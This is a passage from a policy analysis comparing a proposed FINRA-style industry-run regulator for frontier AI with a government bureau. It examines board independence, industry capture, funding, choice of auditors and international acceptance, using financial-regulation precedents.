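If its courts allow it, a country can give the head of an AI regulator a fixed term and protection from dismissal, which Congress can no longer do for the head of an American regulator. Bokkerink's departure shows that these safeguards may achieve little if ministers can simply ask someone to go. A law could at least require ministers to publish their reasons and let a parliamentary committee question the person leaving.

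Growth objectives would cause more trouble in AI than in banking, because governments are competing for developers' investment. If a legislature insists on one, it could let the regulator consider growth only when choosing between equally safe options. The regulator would then have to choose the cheaper of two equally good ways to test a model, but could not shorten the test to please a developer.

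Australian law also lets the minister give ASIC written directions about its general policies and priorities, but not about a particular case. This limit is useful, but a "general" AI policy could still be aimed at one developer, so an AI version of the law should require the minister to publish every direction before it takes effect.

The temptation to negotiate would also be stronger. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, would risk losing its voluntary access to models if it also had to take developers to court. If Britain creates a power to penalize developers, Hayne's advice suggests giving it to a separate team or body.

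The Australian advisers' revolt shows the risk of making other firms pay for a big case. If a regulator spent £10 million suing one of five AI developers and added the cost to the next levy, the other four would pay most of it and would press the government to stop the case. The regulator could instead build up a litigation reserve in years with few cases and refill it from penalties when it wins.

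An ombudsman would suit AI products that cause losses to particular people, such as a chatbot subscription that keeps charging after the customer cancels. It would help much less where the harm is hard to value in money. Even though the FCA knows the interest rate, commission and payments on most of the car loans in its scheme, it is still arguing over the amounts.

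## Would an industry-run body modelled on FINRA avoid the bureau's weaknesses?

A private AI regulator would be better protected than the bureau against the two methods that did the bureau the most damage in 2025. A president could not dismiss its directors, and its funding would not depend on a request from an acting director. But it would still answer to a government agency that the president would almost certainly control, and industry representatives would sit on its board.

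### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American securities brokers. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Brokerages that deal with the public have to join, and the more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, supervises FINRA.

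FINRA's staff examine brokers' records much as the bureau's examiners inspect lenders' files. A firm accused of breaking a rule can settle or defend itself before a hearing panel. If it loses, it can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business because membership is compulsory. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use (FINRA, 2026), which gives it less reason to raise money through fines.

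FINRA drafts its own rules, but most need the SEC's approval. The SEC has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The bureau took 11 to 20 months to turn its major proposals into final rules. The actual difference is smaller, because FINRA also spends time consulting its members before filing a proposal.

FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. The board appoints them from candidates its nominating committee chooses. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, with separate seats for large and small firms. The board's chair, Scott Curtis, is the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a large financial firm whose brokers FINRA regulates. FINRA's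 members re-elected him as a governor in July, FINRA (2026) reported.

### FINRA's record

The public majority dates from a failure of self-regulation in the 1990s. NASD then owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers avoided quoting many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had not properly investigated the dealers and that dealers had too much influence over its regulatory work. NASD had to accept 14 undertakings, including one on public representation.

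FINRA now wants to reverse that majority. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), it asked the SEC on 2 November to approve a smaller board with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest version would have seven industry seats and five public ones. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that it no longer has the conflict of interest behind the 1996 scandal, because NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. But brokers would still help govern the body that can fine them, which is a more basic conflict.

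FINRA has also missed large frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit with the help of a brokerage FINRA regulated. A committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's examiners also visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud. The SEC missed both frauds for years too, so these cases do not show that private examiners are worse than government ones.

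FINRA's enforcement has recently become gentler. The *FINRA Progress Report* by Ascent RegTech, a company that sells compliance software, says that suspensions of individuals fell by 33.6 per cent and repayments ordered for customers by 28.8 per cent. FINRA expelled four firms in 2024 and one in 2025. These declines may reflect better behaviour by brokers, and the expulsions are too few to establish a trend. But Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* says that an outside review has recommended more alternatives to formal cases and that FINRA appears open to its proposals. Ascent RegTech expects the industry to welcome the change until "the winds shift during a subsequent administration". If that is right, a private board has not kept FINRA's enforcement separate from national politics.

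### From an article in April to a stalled order

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a law graduate who had worked at the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA-style regulator for AI. In June, the three leading American developers each published a plan for federal oversight but disagreed about who should be in charge.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would keep the work in government. It proposes strengthening CAISI, the federal testing institute, and eventually requiring the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation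 Administration, that could block releases from its first day.

Only Google chose the FINRA model. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, with independent directors and industry representatives on its board. It suggests that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department could supervise the organization. Google lists the American Medical Association among its precedents, which is a poor example because the association does not license doctors or make rules that bind all of them. FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the power grid are much closer precedents.

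FARO's first job would be to oversee yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls these audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Developers could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished its report, which would go to FARO confidentially. Auditors would work from "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", such as model cards, in which developers describe their own models. An auditor limited to these documents might never see access logs showing that employees had started using a model before its safety tests.

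Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published his own version on 14 July. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted developers to fund a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and someone from the open-source community. The body would review models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis told Axios he hoped to have it running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

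Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The story, republished in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), says the regulator would report to the SEC and give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a role in setting safety standards. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or which tests it would run.

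The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis quotes the post in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), which also describes a Treasury plan for a body that would report to a Treasury official, so the choice of supervisor may have changed since July.

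By early December neither the president nor Congress had created the body. An executive order could at most have started a voluntary version, because only Congress can require developers to join. Thomas suggests first setting up a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors cooperate for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the body's standards.

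### Thomas's design

In his July article, Thomas proposes a regulator designed so that neither the industry nor the government could control it alone. All developers above the computing threshold would have to join, and they would elect the industry governors rather than each getting a seat. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

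A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and, separately, from a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervising agency could veto the choice. Thomas would turn CAISI into that agency, moving it out of the standards institute but keeping it in the Commerce Department.

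Technical staff would draft rules for the board to approve, and every rule would need the agency's consent. The agency could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the board's response was inadequate. This combines the federal energy regulator's power to order the power grid's standards body to propose a rule with the SEC's power to add to or delete from FINRA's rules. Thomas expects the threat to keep the board working, since developers would rather draft a rule themselves than have officials do it.

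To prevent abuse of this power, the agency could act only on listed subjects, after public comment and with stated reasons. Developers could challenge its actions in court.

Most enforcement would begin with an examination. If a developer disputed a finding, the regulator would first seek a settlement that fixed the problem. The few unresolved cases would go to a formal hearing, with appeals to the board, then to the agency, and then to a federal court. The regulator would use lighter sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of models already in use. Either could act if the other did nothing.

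Thomas would also have each developer appoint safety officers, possibly licensed by the regulator. Officers from different companies would form a committee that could warn the board directly. An officer with a portable licence might find it easier to refuse to approve a bad evaluation, because she would have a professional reputation to protect outside her company.

### Would a private board be independent of the president?

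Thomas mainly argues that a private board can recover some of the independence that federal agencies lost in *Trump v. Slaughter*, though he accepts that the supervising agency will follow the party in power wherever Congress puts it. Gadinis draws the opposite conclusion from the ruling. He argues that every proposal ends with a federal official whom the president can fire at will.

That official is needed because the private nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give private parties the final say over rules that bind others. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a government commission decided on them. The private body can do most of the work, but it must remain subordinate to the government.

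Courts still enforce this limit. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against the private regulator of American horse racing because the FTC could reject its rules but not rewrite them. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. Appeals courts then upheld the regulator's rulemaking but disagreed about whether it could enforce the rules as independently of the FTC as it did.

FINRA faced its own court challenge from Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage it was trying to expel through a fast procedure. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling did not affect FINRA's other powers, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025. It would still matter in an AI emergency, because an industry-run body's order to shut down a developer's main product might also need government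 review first. Thomas's design mostly avoids this problem by leaving such suspensions to the agency, but a political appointee would then decide the most serious cases.

More government control would solve one constitutional problem but create another, because if officials choose and direct the governors, a court may decide that they are really government officers whom the president must be able to remove. Congress called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, a private corporation, for example, but had the SEC appoint its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down their protection from dismissal. The SEC removed the board's chair in 2021, and another chair left in 2025 after the SEC's new head asked her to resign. Thomas's governors would be better protected because their own board would choose them, though he would let Congress name the first ones.

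A president who wanted to stop the regulator could not dismiss its staff, end its lease or order it to drop a case, so it would be much better protected than the bureau. But the president's appointee at the supervising agency could reject its rules, veto its new governors and overturn its decisions on appeal. The agency would also approve its budget, and a refusal could have the same effect as Vought's request for zero dollars. Congress could prevent this by letting last year's budget continue until the agency approved a new one. It could also let governors stay in office until someone replaced them.

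A private board gives much less protection to a company out of favour with the White House. The agency could enforce the rules itself, so a president could punish a developer without the board's help. The board would mainly be useful as a source of evidence. If its examiners had found a model acceptable and the agency suspended it anyway, the developer could use their findings in court.

### Could developers capture their own regulator?

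Thomas treats independent governors as a main defence against capture, but his appointment procedure would give the industry a veto over them. He wants both industry and independent governors to approve appointments so that developers will respect the people judging them. On a board with five industry governors and seven independent ones, three industry votes could block any new independent governor. If two independent governors left and the industry blocked their replacements, the board would be tied at five each. It would be safer to let the independent governors choose new ones alone, after hearing the industry's objections.

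Even governors who start out honest can lose sight of the public's priorities. Nguyen and colleagues report concerns about "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among public representatives gradually move a board away from those priorities. FINRA has asked to end its public majority, which is a more direct warning. The statute should set the number of public and industry seats, so that neither the regulator nor its supervisor can change it.

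Elections are a less useful safeguard in a small industry. FINRA's members include thousands of brokerages with different interests. If an AI regulator had five members with one vote each, three could win every seat by voting together. If votes depended on revenue, the largest company might win alone. Investments between companies make this worse. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic. The law could reserve a seat for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small brokerages.

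Large developers could also write rules that their rivals could not afford. Tests costing $20 million would use 0.04 per cent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 2 per cent at one with $1 billion. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors, and would give self-regulation only a narrow role within public oversight.

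Thomas would let the supervising agency decide which companies must join and what rules apply to models with freely downloadable weights. Incumbents would then not control two of the decisions they would be most tempted to bend in their own favor. He also expects rivalry to help, because each developer will want strict enforcement of rules that burden its competitors more. But rivals can still agree when they all benefit, as Nasdaq's dealers did when they kept a wide gap between their buying and selling prices despite competing every day. An exemption from antitrust law, which Thomas says safety cooperation would need, should therefore cover tests and incident reports but not prices or release dates. A coordinated slowdown like the one Hassabis imagines would need separate government approval.

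Companies can influence a regulator's agenda as well as its rules. A Tech Policy Press critique of Google's plan argues that the company is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". FARO would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing laws, with some amendments, would cover chatbots and other widely used products. That division is sensible for technical testing, but it would leave parents' concerns about chatbots off the new body's agenda.

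Government regulators have these problems too, and Thomas is right that no design avoids them. The argument for using private experts is also serious. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarizes a paper by Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier thinks government lacks the expertise and speed to judge frontier models, but warns that audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in ways its supporters may not acknowledge.

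### Who chooses the auditor?

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with credit-rating agencies is mainly a warning against letting companies choose who judges them. Banks hired agencies such as Moody's to grade their bonds. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to thousands of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis.

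A brokerage cannot replace FINRA with a more lenient regulator, but AI developers could choose lenient auditors under Google's plan, which would let them hire their own until national benchmarks existed. OpenAI would also have large developers hire an independent auditor every year, though it wants common standards for the audits. Either plan could reduce this risk and still use private auditors if the regulator assigned them, as New York could do with its licensed examiners, and changed them every few years.

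Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, for the public-interest evaluations they want. This would bring in people who look for harms that neither developers nor intelligence agencies worry about. It would also require two very different organisations to agree on what a test result means.

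### Would other countries accept its verdicts?

Google hopes that foreign governments will accept models that FARO has verified, and that the United States will do the same for theirs. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an industry-funded American body that claims to set international standards. Thomas's design would give them another reason to resist, because foreign developers would have to obey the body's rules without a vote. He argues that this is normal because foreign companies already list on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write.

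Accounting may be the better precedent. Gadinis describes how the profession set up an international standards committee in London in 1973. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board cut ties to the industry. Its members worked full-time, gave up their positions at firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Regulators later gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards, although the United States still uses its own for American companies.

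Foreign acceptance of a private body therefore seems possible, but in this case it took decades and came after the body became independent of the industry. It also applied to standards, which each country enforced itself. The European Commission could use an American test result as evidence, but it could not delegate its duty to enforce the AI Act to FARO. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Thomas's board has no such seats, and security clearances would make it difficult to show foreign governors everything.

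### How the model compares with the bureau

| Feature | The bureau | FINRA | Thomas's AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The Federal Reserve, at the director's request | Members' fees | Levy on computing power; agency approves the budget |
| Leadership | One director, whom the president can dismiss | Board with a public majority, which FINRA wants to end | Independent majority; only the board can remove governors |
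| Rules | Issues its own | Most need SEC approval | All need the agency's approval |
| Complaints | Companies must reply; data are public | Accepts complaints and publishes brokers' records | No complaint system described |
| Examinations | Yes | Yes | Yes, including models used only internally |
| Enforcement | Brings its own cases | Fines, suspensions and expulsions | Lighter sanctions; agency handles major cases |

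The private model is stronger on funding and leadership, but it gives up some of the bureau's public accountability. Freedom of information law does not cover FINRA, so journalists cannot use it to demand FINRA's internal emails. Much of what the public knows about the bureau's shutdown comes from its inspector general and the GAO, Congress's auditor. A private regulator would not have this oversight unless Congress provided for it. The GAO already reviews how well the SEC oversees FINRA, and an AI law could also let the GAO inspect the private regulator's files.

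It would also be harder to make a private regulator do its job. The bureau's staff and several non-profits went to court when its leaders stopped work that Dodd-Frank required. Thomas would give his regulator a legal duty to enforce its rules, but only the supervising agency could punish neglect. If the president and the industry both wanted the regulator to do little, the agency would have no reason to act. Congress could let state attorneys general, whom neither the president nor the board could dismiss, sue to enforce the duty.
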